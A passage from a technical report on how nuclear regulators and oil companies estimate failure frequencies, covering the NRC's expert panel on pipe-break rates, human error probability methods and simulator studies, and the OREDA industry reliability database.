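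The panelists worked out their answers separately, and each discussed them with NRC staff in a day-long interview. The panel then met to compare reasoning. Members could revise their answers, but most did not.

At the first meeting, panelists and staff had taken a test of how well they judged their own uncertainty. They gave 90 percent ranges for facts such as the number of American men aged 65 or over and the rates of chronic diseases among them. Well-judged ranges would have contained the true value about 90 percent of the time, but theirs did so 82 percent of the time for the population question, 61 percent for disease rates, and 71 to 72 percent for ratios between disease rates.

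The NRC took the better results for ratios as support for its method. The support is weak because only about 16 people answered and the ratio questions may have been easier. The test is stronger evidence that the participants were overconfident, even about ordinary quantities.

### Correcting for overconfidence

The NRC widened panelists' ranges only where they were relatively narrow. It also tried widening every panelist's range, but judged the resulting increases in the estimates too large to justify. With no correction, the estimates would have been modestly lower.

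The NRC used lognormal distributions, so widening a range also raised the mean, as with the WASH-1400 ranges. Some panelists gave upper bounds 1,000 times their median, which would put the mean at 6,747 times the median. The NRC considered this unreasonable and cut off the distribution at the 99.9th percentile, which lowers the mean to about 1,300 times the median. The NRC chose this cutoff itself because the panelists had given no information beyond the 95th percentile.

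### The estimates by break size

The NRC combined the panelists' estimates by taking their geometric mean (the *n*th root of the product of *n* numbers) separately for the medians, the means, and the 5th and 95th percentiles. The table shows the combined means for reactors after 25 years of operation, with the 5th to 95th percentile range in brackets.

| Leak rate, gallons per minute | Break diameter, inches | Pressurized water reactors, per million years | Boiling water reactors, per million years |
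|---|---|---|---|
| Over 100 | 0.5 | 7,300 (690–23,000) | 650 (33–2,300) |
| Over 1,500 | 1.6–1.9 | 640 (7.6–2,400) | 130 (3.0–480) |
| Over 5,000 | 3–3.3 | 16 (0.21–61) | 29 (0.60–110) |
| Over 25,000 | 7 | 1.6 (0.014–6.1) | 7.3 (0.086–29) |
| Over 100,000 | 14–18 | 0.20 (0.00041–0.58) | 1.5 (0.0077–5.9) |
| Over 500,000 | 31–41 | 0.029 (0.000035–0.081) | 0.0063 (0.0000063–0.018) |

The ranges reflect the uncertainty the panelists expressed, but not the differences between them. The NRC calculated separate confidence intervals for those differences, and some spanned a factor of 1,000. The estimates also leave out earthquakes and stuck-open valves, and are based on the assumption that regulators will continue to find and correct poor safety practices.

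The panel's estimates can be compared with operating experience only for the smallest breaks. For boiling water reactors, the panel estimated 650 per million years, close to the recorded rate of 550. For steam generator tubes, it estimated 3,700, against a recorded rate of 3,200. For other small breaks in pressurized water reactors, its estimate of 1,900 was almost five times the recorded rate of 400. The panelists deliberately chose a figure above the recorded rate because a form of stress corrosion new to these reactors was affecting small parts.

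For large breaks, the panel's estimates were lower than those in NUREG/CR-5750 by a factor of only about two or three. The NRC called this agreement "somewhat surprising" because the methods were so different. But the two studies were not independent. Galyean had co-written NUREG/CR-5750, and Schulz, who had co-written the rupture formula, was on the panel. Galyean also cited the same work by Beliczey and Schulz to support how he scaled his base cases by size.

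### Geometric and arithmetic averages

How the panelists' answers were averaged affected the combined estimates more than any other step the NRC tested. The table below shows why, using four of the answers, which the NRC published anonymously. It applies the NRC's method, without the correction for overconfidence, to estimates for breaks above 500,000 gallons a minute in the main coolant pipes of a pressurized water reactor.

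| Breaks per billion reactor-years | Median | Mean |
|---|---|---|
| Panelist A | 0.60 | 0.67 |
| Panelist B | 3.7 | 9.6 |
| Panelist C | 0.27 | 360 |
| Panelist E | 0.17 | 7.9 |
| **Geometric average** | **0.57** | **12** |
| **Arithmetic average** | **1.2** | **95** |

Panelist C accounts for 95 percent of the arithmetic average of the means, which is eight times the geometric average. Panelist C's mean is so high because the panelist set the upper bound at 1,000 times the median. The median itself was not especially pessimistic, since it was below both averages.

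One argument for the arithmetic average is that a PRA needs the expected frequency. If the four panelists are equally likely to be right, the expected frequency is the arithmetic average of their means. A geometric average gives less weight to the possibility that the highest estimate is correct. A related method, the mixture distribution, averages the panelists' full distributions with equal weights. Its mean is the same arithmetic average.

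The NRC defended the geometric average as closer to a group consensus because it was near the median panelist's estimate and no single extreme answer dominated it. The NRC also cited general agreement with operating experience, but that agreement applies only to small breaks.

Another drawback of geometric averages is that the parts need not add up to the total. The panel's figures for tube ruptures and other small breaks, 3,700 and 1,900, add up to 5,600, but its figure for all small breaks is 7,300.

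Two outside reviewers, the statistician Corwin Atwood and the decision analyst Alan Brothers, made the averaging method a focus of their review. The NRC responded by adding results for a mixture distribution, which it called the most reasonable alternative. Both alternatives gave significantly higher means and 95th percentiles than the geometric average. The NRC therefore declined to recommend one set of frequencies for every purpose and considered all the results when it proposed a new design limit.

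The case for the arithmetic average is stronger in principle for calculating expected risk. But with answers like these, its value depends mainly on one panelist's upper bound and on where the NRC cut off the distribution. An analyst can at least calculate the plant's risk with both averages and see whether the decision changes.

### From the panel's estimates to the NRC's plant models

A risk model needs one frequency each for small, medium and large breaks, so analysts had to convert the panel's six break sizes into three. *Estimating Loss-of-Coolant Accident Frequencies for the Standardized Plant Analysis Risk Models* (Eide, Rasmuson and Atwood, 2008) proposed two ways to do this for the NRC's plant models. Both used the geometric averages, because the models are meant to use typical values and the arithmetic averages mostly reflected the highest individual estimates.

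The difference was in where a large break begins. Owners' own risk studies typically put the boundary at about 6 inches for pressurized water reactors. The panel's closest sizes were 3 inches, at 16 breaks per million years, and 7 inches, at 1.6. Eide and colleagues assumed that frequency follows a power of the diameter between those points, which gives:

**16 × (6 ÷ 3)^−2.72 = 2.4 per million calendar years**

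They then divided by 0.9, because reactors run about 90 percent of the time, and got 2.7 per million years of operation. In their other method, they defined a large break by its flow rate, 5,000 gallons a minute. The panel had calculated that this flow corresponds to a 3-inch break, so they divided the frequency for that size, 16 per million years, by 0.9 and got 17.8 per million years of operation.

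| Pressurized water reactors, breaks per million years of operation | Small | Medium | Large |
|---|---|---|---|
| Boundaries from owners' studies | 854 | 135 | 2.7 |
| Boundaries from flow rates | 761 | 326 | 17.8 |
| NUREG/CR-6928 (2007) | 577 | 510 | 1.3 |
| NUREG/CR-5750 (1999) | 500 | 40 | 5.0 |

The large-break frequencies in the first three rows all come from the same elicitation, but the highest is 13 times the lowest. NUREG/CR-6928 used a different interpretation of a draft of the panel's results. Much of the gap between the first two rows arises because a 4-inch break counts as medium in one and large in the other. An analyst who combines a frequency from one row with a plant-response model from a study that uses different size boundaries would therefore misstate the risk. Eide and colleagues had not chosen between their two methods when they published the paper.

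They also updated the panel's estimate for small breaks with experience from 2004 to 2007, when US pressurized water reactors ran for a combined 252 years without one. Starting from a gamma(0.382, 195) prior, the update lowered the mean from 1,960 to 854 per million years. Under that prior, the chance of seeing no small breaks in 252 years was 73 percent. The panel's distribution was so wide that it had little influence on the result, so even this unsurprising record more than halved the estimate. Eide and colleagues suggested that the original estimate might still suit plants especially prone to the new form of corrosion.

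### Pipe-failure databases and the 2024 reassessment

Service data on pipes have improved since NUREG/CR-5750. In the 1990s, the Swedish nuclear regulator began a database of pipe failures that recorded the cause of each one. The Barsebäck-1 study used it to estimate a separate rate for each kind of damage. Analysts can divide the number of failures by the number of similar parts in service, such as welds or pipe bends, and apply the resulting rate to a plant with a different layout.

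The database listed 2,416 failures in 1998 and about 4,600 by June 2004. Its compilers were also adding older events they had missed, so rates calculated from the early version would have been too low. An international project took over this work, and that project's successor is the Component Operational Experience, Degradation and Ageing Programme (CODAP), run by the OECD's Nuclear Energy Agency. Lydell also maintains a private database of pipe failures called PIPExp.

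The NRC reassessed the panel's estimates when it considered allowing more highly enriched fuel. Sallaberry, Brust and colleagues (2025) report the results, which reflect knowledge as of 2024, in *Reexamination of NUREG-1829 Loss-of-Coolant Accident (LOCA) Frequency Estimates*. They repeated three of the base cases with xLPR, a newer fracture-mechanics program. No simulation of the hot leg produced a LOCA, so they could calculate only an upper limit on the frequency of LOCAs there. A few simulations of the surge line and the recirculation pipes produced LOCAs.

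All the new results were within or below the range of the original base cases. This is an easy test to pass, since the original hot-leg estimates for the smallest breaks differed by a factor of about 40,000.

Sallaberry and colleagues also used CODAP data on pipes wider than 6 inches to update the rate of cracks and leaks, then multiplied it by the probability that such damage leads to a LOCA, as NUREG/CR-5750 had done. The estimates for breaks above 25,000 gallons a minute fell by at least a factor of ten, which would lower the panel's figure for a pressurized water reactor from 1.6 per million years to 0.16 or less. They attribute the reduction to better water chemistry, more inspections, more resistant materials and treatments that relieve stress in welds.

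The lower figures are not an independent check on the panel's estimates, however, because Sallaberry and colleagues divided the panel's own LOCA frequencies by the earlier rate of cracks and leaks to get the probability that a crack or leak leads to a LOCA. The new data show that pipes crack and leak less often, but the chance that a damaged pipe breaks still comes from the experts' judgment in 2004. Lydell, who had supplied one of the panel's base cases, was also an author of the reassessment.

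Sallaberry and colleagues concluded that 20 years of new data and better models gave no reason to raise the panel's estimates. That conclusion is better supported than the exact size of the reduction, because neither of the two different methods produced a higher frequency.

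## Human error probabilities and the lack of data behind them

Many of the probabilities for operator errors come from expert judgment, as they do for large pipe breaks. PRAs need these probabilities because equipment alone often can't keep a reactor safe. For example, if a tube in a steam generator ruptures, the crew has to work out which generator is leaking, isolate it, and then cool and depressurize the reactor. Analysts assign each task a human error probability, the chance that the crew fails at it on one occasion. They also assign probabilities to mistakes made before an accident, such as leaving a valve closed after a test. They call this work human reliability analysis (HRA).

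### Why errors are harder to count than pump failures

A plant can use its test schedule to estimate how often its generators start. Nobody counts how often operators read a gauge or turn a switch correctly, so even a complete list of errors could not be converted into an error probability. Any such list would also be incomplete, because operators notice and correct many slips within seconds.

Accidents that test a crew are also rare. At the recorded rate of 3,200 tube ruptures per million reactor-years, 60 pressurized water reactors together would have about one every five years.

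The circumstances of an accident can also greatly change the probability of human error. In a simulator study described below, all 14 crews isolated the ruptured steam generator when their instruments worked, but only seven did when some radiation instruments had failed. Averaging the two results would give an error probability that is wrong for both situations.

### THERP

The best-known HRA method, the Technique for Human Error Rate Prediction (THERP), grew out of work at Sandia in the 1960s, where Alan Swain and his colleagues collected error data mainly to support the reliability of nuclear weapons assembly. Swain applied the method to reactors in WASH-1400. Swain and Guttmann (1980) issued a draft handbook for comment, and Sandia published the final *Handbook of human-reliability analysis with emphasis on nuclear power plant applications* (NUREG/CR-1278) in 1983.

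*A Procedure for Conducting a Human Reliability Analysis for Nuclear Power Plants* (Bell and Swain, 1983) explains how to apply the handbook. The analyst breaks a task into steps, looks up an error probability for each step in the handbook's tables, and adjusts it for conditions such as stress. The analyst then allows for dependence between steps and for the chance that someone catches the error.

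For example, a technician may have to reopen a valve as one step on a long checklist. The handbook gives a 0.003 probability that someone who ticks off each step will omit a particular one. A second person who checks the work against written instructions has a 0.1 probability of missing the error. The probability that the valve stays closed is therefore 0.003 × 0.1, or 0.0003.

That calculation treats the two people as independent, but a checker who trusts the technician may not look closely. THERP has five levels of dependence, each with a formula for the probability of a second error once the first has occurred. In the table, *p* is the second error's usual probability, and the last column shows the chance that both errors occur if each has a probability of 0.01.

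| Dependence | Probability of the second error after the first | Both errors, if *p* = 0.01 |
|---|---|---|
| Zero | *p* | 0.0001 |
| Low | (1 + 19*p*) ÷ 20 | 0.0006 |
| Moderate | (1 + 6*p*) ÷ 7 | 0.0015 |
| High | (1 + *p*) ÷ 2 | 0.005 |
| Complete | 1 | 0.01 |

The analyst's choice of dependence level can change the result by a factor of 100. Under high dependence, the second error has a probability of at least 0.5, however easy the step.

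Most of the numbers in the tables are estimates, although they look like records of observed errors. Swain (1978), in *Summary of Project to Develop Handbook of Human Reliability Analysis*, called them "derived" data. In the final handbook, Swain and Guttmann acknowledged that they had few measurements from nuclear plants. They extrapolated some probabilities from other kinds of work and based others on their own judgment. The uncertainty range around each number is therefore largely a judgment too.

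### SPAR-H

THERP takes a lot of work, so the NRC uses a shorter method, SPAR-H, in its own plant models. Idaho National Laboratory documented it in NUREG/CR-6883 in 2005. SPAR-H starts from a probability of 0.01 for a diagnosis error and 0.001 for an error in carrying out an action. The analyst multiplies each probability by factors for eight conditions: available time, stress, complexity, training, procedures, the quality of controls and instruments, fitness for duty, and work processes.

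When three or more conditions are worse than normal, simple multiplication could give a probability above 1. The analyst then uses this formula, in which *N* is the starting probability and *M* is the product of the multipliers:

**error probability = *N* × *M* ÷ (*N* × (*M* − 1) + 1)**

Suppose a crew has to identify a ruptured steam generator after some of its radiation instruments have failed. An analyst might choose high stress (2), moderate complexity (2) and poor instruments (10), so *M* is 40:

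**0.01 × 40 ÷ (0.01 × 39 + 1) = 0.29**

Isolating the generator is an action, and under high stress its error probability is 0.001 × 2, or 0.002. The total is still about 0.29.

Other analysts could reasonably make different choices:

| Analyst's judgment of the diagnosis | *M* | Probability of a diagnosis error |
|---|---|---|
| High stress, moderate complexity, poor instruments | 40 | 0.29 |
| High stress, high complexity, poor instruments | 100 | 0.50 |
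| High stress, high complexity, misleading instruments | 500 | 0.83 |
| Procedures lead the crew to the answer, so no diagnosis is needed | – | 0 |

The second row matches the simulator result of seven failures in 14 attempts, but the match is not evidence for the method, because anyone who knows the result can pick multipliers to fit it. The last row counts only the action, which lowers the total to 0.002. Several teams in the simulator study also counted only the action.

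SPAR-H's multipliers have a similar origin to THERP's numbers. Boring and Blackman (2007) traced how the developers chose them, because NUREG/CR-6883 did not explain this clearly. The developers took many from THERP and used expert judgment where neither THERP nor other sources had anything suitable. Agreement between SPAR-H and THERP is therefore weak evidence that either is right.

### Comparing predictions with simulator crews

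The largest test of these methods took place in a full-scale simulator of a pressurized water reactor at the Halden Reactor Project in Norway. *The International HRA Empirical Study* (NRC, 2014) reports that 14 licensed crews each faced a basic and a complex version of two accidents, a steam generator tube rupture and a loss of feedwater. Thirteen teams of analysts, most using different methods, predicted the probability of failure for each task. The analysts did not know how the crews had performed, and the staff who scored the crews did not know the predictions.

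The teams' predictions for the same task typically differed by a factor of about 100 for the tube rupture and 10 or slightly more for the loss of feedwater, even after the highest and lowest were excluded. No method gave consistently high or low predictions, so a regulator can't assume that a particular method errs on the safe side.

The most serious misses were on the hardest tasks, where many teams predicted far too few failures. The table shows results for two teams that used ASEP, a simplified version of THERP. One also used THERP's own tables. The last column gives the probability of a result at least that far from the prediction if the prediction were right and every crew were equally likely to fail.

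| Task | Predicted error probability | Crews that failed | Chance of such a result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Isolate the ruptured generator, complex version | 0.02 | 7 of 14 | 4 in a billion |
| Depressurize the reactor, complex version | 0.025 | 2 of 14 | 5% |
| Depressurize the reactor, basic version | 0.004 | 1 of 14 | 5% |
| Start backup cooling late, after missing the first deadline | 0.31 | 0 of 7 | 7% |

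Only the first prediction is clearly wrong. On another task, every crew failed, although one team had predicted an error probability of 0.025. The NRC attributes much of the optimism to an assumption that crews no longer have to diagnose anything once they are following the emergency procedures. But the crews had to keep interpreting the plant's condition as they worked through the steps.

The last row is a test of dependence. After a loss of feedwater, a crew can cool the reactor by releasing hot coolant through a relief valve and pumping in cold water. In the complex version, failed level instruments hid the signal to begin, and seven of the ten crews analyzed did not start before the steam generators ran dry. All seven still started before the core would have been damaged. Under THERP's high dependence, the chance of all seven crews recovering is below 1 percent, but under moderate dependence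 it could be as high as 34 percent. The result is therefore strong evidence against high dependence, but not against moderate dependence. The NRC attributes the recoveries to new information the crews received as conditions changed, which analysts miss if they consider only whether the same people are using the same procedure.

Even counting failures requires interpretation. Of the three crews that started the cooling in time, only one had recognized the falling water level. The other two were responding to high reactor pressure, which their own difficulties had helped to cause. In the complex tube rupture, the procedure required crews to reduce the reactor pressure until it fell below the pressure in the ruptured generator, but seven crews stopped too early. The study counted only one of the seven as a failure for this reason, because most came close. It counted another crew as a failure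 for taking too long. Applying the procedure literally would have raised the failure rate from 0.14 to at least 0.5.

Fourteen crews are too few to test a prediction for an easy task, because no failures in 14 attempts is consistent with error probabilities from 0.0001 to 0.13. The NRC therefore also ranked the tasks by how much trouble the crews had with them and compared the teams' rankings with that order.

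### Different analysts using the same method

Because nearly every Halden team used a different method, the NRC could not tell how much of the disagreement came from the analysts. *The U.S. HRA Empirical Study* (Forester, Liao and colleagues, 2016) assigned each of four methods to at least two teams. Its nine teams, unlike the Halden teams, could visit the plant and interview its trainers. Four crews from the plant then responded to three accidents in its simulator, although one crew could not complete one of them.

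The predictions still differed significantly, but less than at Halden. ASEP teams tended to agree more closely than SPAR-H teams. Forester and colleagues suggest that the plant visits may have helped, but some analysts had taken part in the first study and most knew its results, so the smaller spread does not clearly show that the methods had become more reliable.

Some of the agreement was also superficial, because teams with similar totals sometimes disagreed about whether the main danger was a wrong diagnosis or a mistake in carrying out the response. They also interpreted interviews with the same trainers differently, gave different amounts of credit for catching errors, and attributed the same difficulty to different factors. Better instructions could reduce some of these differences, but Forester and colleagues do not expect them to eliminate the need for judgment.

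The crew data provide little evidence about accuracy. If all four crews succeed at a task, the result rules out only error probabilities above 0.53, at 95 percent confidence.

### Collecting errors from training

Operators train regularly in simulators, so researchers can collect data on far more attempts there than in special experiments. They can also record both successes and failures, which provides the missing denominator, the total number of attempts.

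*The SACADA database for human reliability and human performance* describes how the NRC built its database, SACADA, with the company that operates the South Texas Project plant. The plant began using it in 2012. The database held about 7,000 data points in 2014. By 2019 it held about 25,000, according to NRC slides, and Taiwan Power Company and the Grand Gulf plant in Mississippi were also participating. The South Texas Project also provided the simulator for the US study, so much of the American evidence comes from one plant.

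Kim, Chang and colleagues (2021), in *SACADA and HuREX part 2*, explain how analysts turn these records into error probabilities. Trainers divide each accident into short tasks. One version of the tube rupture has 14, such as reporting the alarm and identifying the ruptured generator. The record for each task includes its result, its main mental demand (detecting, understanding, deciding or acting) and conditions such as workload. To estimate the probability of failing a whole response, the analyst combines the tasks that are critical to it:

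**probability of failure = 1 − product of (1 − error probability of each critical task)**

If a response has five critical tasks, each with an error probability of 0.01, the probability of at least one error is 1 − 0.99⁵, or about 0.049. This calculation treats the tasks as independent. A crew that misunderstands the accident may fail several tasks at once, in which case the calculation overestimates the probability of at least one error.

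The main difficulty is that SACADA distinguishes so many combinations of conditions, from 60,000 to 3 million for each type of mental demand. One extract had 25,784 data points for 2,014 tasks, or about 13 per task, so most combinations must be empty. Analysts therefore pool tasks with similar conditions. Some use expert judgment to decide which conditions are similar. Others check whether two groups of tasks have overlapping uncertainty ranges and close means, but small samples produce wide ranges that overlap easily, which can make different conditions look alike.

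A third approach updates a prior for each combination. Kim and colleagues mention a prior with a weight of only 0.001 attempts, so the estimate depends almost entirely on the data. A few successes can then produce an absurdly low estimate. If the prior error probability is 0.01 and crews succeed in all five recorded attempts, the new estimate is 0.000002. The Jeffreys prior would give 0.083. Five attempts are too few to justify the first estimate, and the second depends mostly on the prior.

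The Korea Atomic Energy Research Institute (KAERI) has a separate database, HuREX. KAERI specialists study videos and logs from training and record errors for much smaller tasks, such as checking a single indicator. The data from one simulator, for the APR1400 reactor, fill about 45,000 rows. HuREX's larger row count is not directly comparable with SACADA's, because one step of a procedure can contain 15 of these tasks. Rows from the same crew and session are also related, so the full set provides less evidence than 45,000 independent attempts would.

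KAERI uses HuREX in a newer method, EMBRACE, which it was still developing in 2026. EMBRACE is meant to replace methods such as THERP in digital control rooms, where operators work from screens and computerized procedures.

NRC staff took a broader approach with IDHEAS-DATA, a collection of human error data from the published literature. It includes operational and simulator data, which staff generalized to fit common types of task and condition. The collection provides more evidence for conditions that nuclear crews rarely meet, but the analyst has to assume that an error rate from other work still applies in a control room.

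The NRC developed the IDHEAS-ECA method for its own risk assessments in 2019 and has explored using it in place of SPAR-H. The agency also needed data from fully digital control rooms, so it asked Idaho National Laboratory to re-examine HuREX and the laboratory's own experiments, called SHEEP. The laboratory studied how self-checking, checking by colleagues and automation affect errors. SHEEP uses a simplified simulator and includes students as well as operators, which makes its data cheaper to collect but harder to apply to licensed crews.

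Unlike the INPO equipment records, part of SACADA is public. The NRC has released data up to March 2019, with the results grouped by mental function and the conditions listed alongside them, so outside analysts can try different ways of pooling the records.

### From the simulator to the plant

Crews in a simulator expect something to go wrong and know that nobody will be hurt. They may be more alert than a crew on an uneventful night shift, and under less stress than a crew in a real accident. These differences could make simulator error rates too high or too low. For diesel generators, Ma could compare routine tests with 597 emergency starts, but serious accidents are too rare for a similar check on crews.

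A simulator's equipment can also differ from the plant's. The Halden simulator had screens, whereas the crews' home plant had conventional panels. The crews practiced beforehand, and observers saw no difficulty with the screens in the complex loss-of-feedwater scenario, although one crew had trouble finding some indications. Kim and colleagues require HuREX users to adjust the data if the plant's procedures or controls differ from the simulator's.

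Researchers also choose which accidents to simulate, so a failure rate in the simulator is not an average for the plant. Suppose the radiation instruments fail in one tube rupture out of 100. If crews fail half the time in those cases and 0.5 percent of the time otherwise, the overall error probability is about 0.01, and half of it comes from the cases with failed instruments. An analyst who models only the basic accident would miss that half, and one who applies the crew failure rate from the harder exercise to every rupture would overestimate the error probability 50-fold.

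Data from real events avoid the problem of an artificial setting. Korean researchers have proposed estimating error probabilities from unexpected reactor shutdowns caused by human error. But shutdown records omit errors that didn't cause a shutdown, and analysts still have to estimate how many times operators did the same task correctly.

### Ranking and false precision

Leaving operator errors out of a PRA amounts to assuming that crews never fail, so even a rough estimate is an improvement. Defenders of the numbers can also argue that analysts often need to know only which tasks are most likely to go wrong. The simulator studies partly support this view. Taken together, the Halden teams' predictions followed the observed order of difficulty for the four hardest tasks in the tube rupture. In the US study, most predicted error probabilities also fell as the tasks became easier.

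But a plant normally has one analysis, not the average of 13. Many individual Halden teams ranked the tasks incorrectly, and some assigned error probabilities within a factor of ten of each other to very different tasks. After the loss of feedwater, the teams as a group predicted higher error probabilities for starting cooling late than for starting it early, although the crews found the late start easier.

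An analyst deciding whether training operators or improving a generator would reduce risk more needs the actual probabilities of human errors, not just their correct ranking. In the two-generator model described earlier, the plant loses all emergency power about 0.00005 times a year. If operators could prevent this by connecting a backup supply, the remaining frequency would be 0.00005 multiplied by their error probability. If estimates of that probability differed by a factor of 100, as the Halden predictions for the tube rupture did, the remaining frequency would differ by the same factor. By contrast, switching from the industry prior to the wide prior for generator starts changed the blackout frequency by only about 14 percent.

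A PRA that multiplies a measured generator failure rate by a human error probability of 0.02 can look much more precise than it is. Using the 0.02 estimate is easiest to justify when the decision would be the same at 0.002 and 0.2, and hardest when a small change in it would determine whether a plant meets a risk limit.

The analyst's explanation of how a crew could fail may be more useful than the probability, because it can lead to better procedures or instruments. The US study shows that this explanation also needs checking. Two teams that estimate the same overall failure probability can recommend different fixes if one expects crews to misread the accident and the other expects them to mishandle the controls.

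## How competing oil and gas companies pool reliability data

Some oil and gas companies that compete for licenses and customers have pooled equipment records like INPO's for more than 40 years through OREDA, the Offshore and Onshore Reliability Data project. To become a full member, a company must contribute its own data as well as money.

### From a regulator's project to a members' company

The Norwegian Petroleum Directorate, then Norway's offshore safety regulator, started OREDA in 1981 to collect reliability data on safety equipment. According to the project's own history, a group of oil companies agreed in 1983 to run it and later extended it to production equipment. Eight companies took part in the first phase. Membership reached 10 or 11 in the late 1990s and fell to seven by 2018.

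Nine companies published the latest handbook, OREDA (2015). OREDA's list of participants has contacts at BP, Eni, Equinor, Gassco, Petrobras and TotalEnergies, but it doesn't include Shell, ConocoPhillips or GdF Suez, which were among the nine publishers.

During the current phase (2024 to 2026), the members turned the project into a non-profit company registered in the UK. Its directors are employees of the member companies. A contractor, OPRAL, manages the daily work, as the certification company DNV and the research institute SINTEF did before it. According to OREDA, membership fees and subscriptions from non-members pay for the database.

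OREDA offers several levels of access:

| User | What the user provides | What the user gets |
|---|---|---|
| Company member | Data of a minimum quality and volume, and an annual fee | The whole database |
| Member's contractor | A signed confidentiality agreement | Up to the whole database, for work for that member |
| Associate member, typically an equipment supplier | A cooperation agreement | Part of the data |
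| Other subscriber | A subscription fee | Part of the data, online |

A new member also owes a late fee, normally in both data and money, for what earlier members collected. Anyone who gives up access may not use or cite the extracted data for ten years.

### What the records contain

At the start of each phase, the members choose which types of equipment to cover. Each machine gets an inventory record with its manufacturer, technical description and operating conditions. Each failure has its own record, linked to the machine, with the date, cause, effect and failure mode. Repair records are linked to the failure, and preventive maintenance records are linked to the machine. Because the inventory includes machines that never failed, it also provides the exposure data that many older failure records lacked.

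*Offshore & onshore reliability data (OREDA®) collection* (Eisinger and Clavé, 2018) describes how OREDA sets equipment boundaries. A compressor unit contains subunits, such as the power transmission and the control system, and each subunit contains maintainable items, such as shaft seals. Diagrams show which parts belong to the unit. These definitions address the boundary problem, which Tomic ranked as the most important problem in generic data.

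The person coding a failure also gives it a severity:

- **Critical:** the unit immediately and completely loses its function.
- **Degraded:** the unit still works, but less well than it should.
- **Incipient:** the unit has a flaw with no immediate effect on its function.

The coder ignores any backup outside the unit's boundary, so a pump that stops is recorded as having a critical failure even if a spare takes over. This suits a fault tree, which models the spare separately. An analyst who used the failure rate for all severities combined would usually overestimate how often pumps stop.

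A shutdown counts as a failure only if maintenance was recorded. If a compressor trips and restarts without repair, the database will not list the trip as a failure, although the same trip could matter in an emergency.

Each company first checks its own data. The project manager then checks them more thoroughly and releases them to an anonymized database. The trade magazine Offshore (2020) reported that in October 2020 OREDA had data from almost 300 installations, with more than 18,000 equipment units, 43,000 failure records and 80,000 maintenance records. That is only about 2.4 failures per unit, including minor ones.

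OREDA's detailed guidelines are internal, but they became the basis for ISO 14224, the international standard for collecting reliability and maintenance data in the petroleum, petrochemical and natural gas industries. The standard was first published in the late 1990s and revised in 2006 and 2016. Many members of the working group that wrote the standard also represented their companies in OREDA. A company outside the project can use the standard to record its failures in a compatible form, making its data easier to combine with OREDA's published rates.

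The project has published those rates in a handbook, issued six times since 1984. It gives failure rates, failure modes and repair times for each class of equipment, but not the underlying records. Both volumes of the 2015 edition cost 6,000 Norwegian kroner.

### Estimating a mean and a spread

The OREDA handbook has to combine data from installations whose true failure rates may differ. Cunha (2025), in *A two-stage Bayesian procedure for failure count data*, describes OREDA's method and provides OREDA failure counts for 25 booster pumps, which raise the pressure in a pipeline. The counts include critical and degraded failures.

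| Installation | Pumps | Failures | Hours | Failures per million hours |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 3 | 9 | 51,649 | 174 |
| 2 | 6 | 37 | 71,898 | 515 |
| 3 | 8 | 15 | 140,537 | 107 |
| 4 | 4 | 10 | 70,406 | 142 |
| 5 | 4 | 11 | 65,803 | 167 |
| **All** | **25** | **82** | **400,293** | **205** |

The first step is to divide all the failures by all the hours, which gives a pooled rate of 205 per million hours. At that rate, installation 2 would have had about 15 failures instead of 37, a difference far too large to be due to chance.

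The second step estimates how much the true rates vary, after subtracting the variation that chance alone would produce:

**variance = (*V* − (*m* − 1) × pooled rate) × *S*₁ ÷ (*S*₁² − *S*₂)**

Here *m* is the number of installations, *S*₁ is the sum of their hours and *S*₂ is the sum of their squared hours. To get *V*, the analyst squares the gap between actual and expected failures at each installation, divides by that installation's hours and adds up the results. For the pumps, the standard deviation (the square root of the variance) is 160 per million hours.

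The last step is a weighted average of the five rates:

**weight = 1 ÷ (pooled rate ÷ installation's hours + variance)**

The weights are nearly proportional to hours when failure rates hardly vary between installations, and nearly equal when the rates vary a lot, because more hours at one site then reveal little about the others. Installation 3 has 35 percent of the hours but only 21 percent of the weight. The weighted mean is 220 failures per million hours.

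A gamma distribution with this mean and standard deviation is gamma(1.90, 8,645), and its 5th and 95th percentiles are 37 and 530 per million hours. Assuming one shared rate and starting from the Jeffreys prior would have given a range of only 170 to 245, far below the rate at installation 2.

Cunha also reports the record of another company's booster pump, which failed 21 times in 35,981 hours (584 failures per million hours). Updating the OREDA distribution with this record gives 513 per million hours. The shared-rate distribution would have given 237, less than half the pump's own rate.

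With only five installations, however, one of them can determine the result. Without installation 2, the variance formula gives a negative number, because the other four differ by less than chance would predict. OREDA's rule in that case is to use the ordinary variance of the installations' rates. The mean then falls to 141 and the standard deviation to 31, and the updated estimate for the other company's pump falls from 513 to 226. If the owner of installation 2 had not joined the project, the other members would have had a much more optimistic and apparently more precise estimate.

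Unlike the NRC's fallback for US nuclear plants, OREDA's rule still treats the installations as different even when the data show no real difference.

### Why rivals contribute

A company with only one of these installations would have between 9 and 37 pump failures to work with. That is enough for a rough estimate but not enough to tell whether its pumps are unusual. The owner of installation 2 could have assumed that booster pumps normally fail that often. Eisinger and Clavé acknowledge that data specific to a company's own equipment will often be better than OREDA's, but say such data rarely exist.

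Sharing reliability data also gives away relatively little competitive advantage. Oil companies buy much of their equipment from the same suppliers, and a pump's failure record does not reveal where its owner plans to drill. But it can help other buyers avoid a weak design. Cunha cites two oil companies that reported saving a total of $70 million by choosing alternative designs, and reliability data played a key role in those decisions.

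The companies also share an interest in safety, since a serious accident at one can bring stricter rules for all. But each still has an incentive to use the others' data without paying to collect its own, and OREDA's membership rules address this. The late fee discourages companies from waiting until others have built the database, and the ten-year restriction discourages them from leaving.

Membership has shrunk despite these rules. Outsiders can buy the handbook or subscribe to part of the database without contributing any records. Their subscriptions help fund the project but may also give some companies less reason to join.

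### Commercial secrets and competition law

OREDA records each machine's owner and installation, and the project manager needs to know where data came from to check them, but members see only an anonymized version. Like the confidentiality of INPO's records, this anonymity is meant to encourage candid reporting. It is harder to guarantee in a group of six, because a member might recognize an unusual machine from its technical description.

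OREDA's public description of its governance does not mention competition law, which would also apply to data sharing between AI companies. According to that description, the member companies are responsible for ensuring that OREDA meets its legal obligations, and the project manager handles routine legal work.

Competition authorities are usually most concerned when rivals exchange current or planned prices, costs and output. OREDA lowers the risk of breaking competition law by collecting mostly past failures and repairs, removing the companies' names and having a third party handle the data. Some risk remains, because repair hours and downtime could reveal something about a company's costs or production if other members could identify the company. An agreement among members to avoid a supplier with a poor record would also be much harder to defend than sharing the record and letting each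 company decide for itself.

### Gaps in the data

Because the members choose which equipment to cover, some classes get little new data. When OREDA concentrated on subsea equipment in the early 2000s, it collected less data on above-water equipment. The 2009 handbook therefore reused older records. OREDA's list of sources shows that the data on all 131 compressors and all 88 gas turbines in the handbook were collected between 1993 and 1999. Only 15 of its 143 electric motors had new data.

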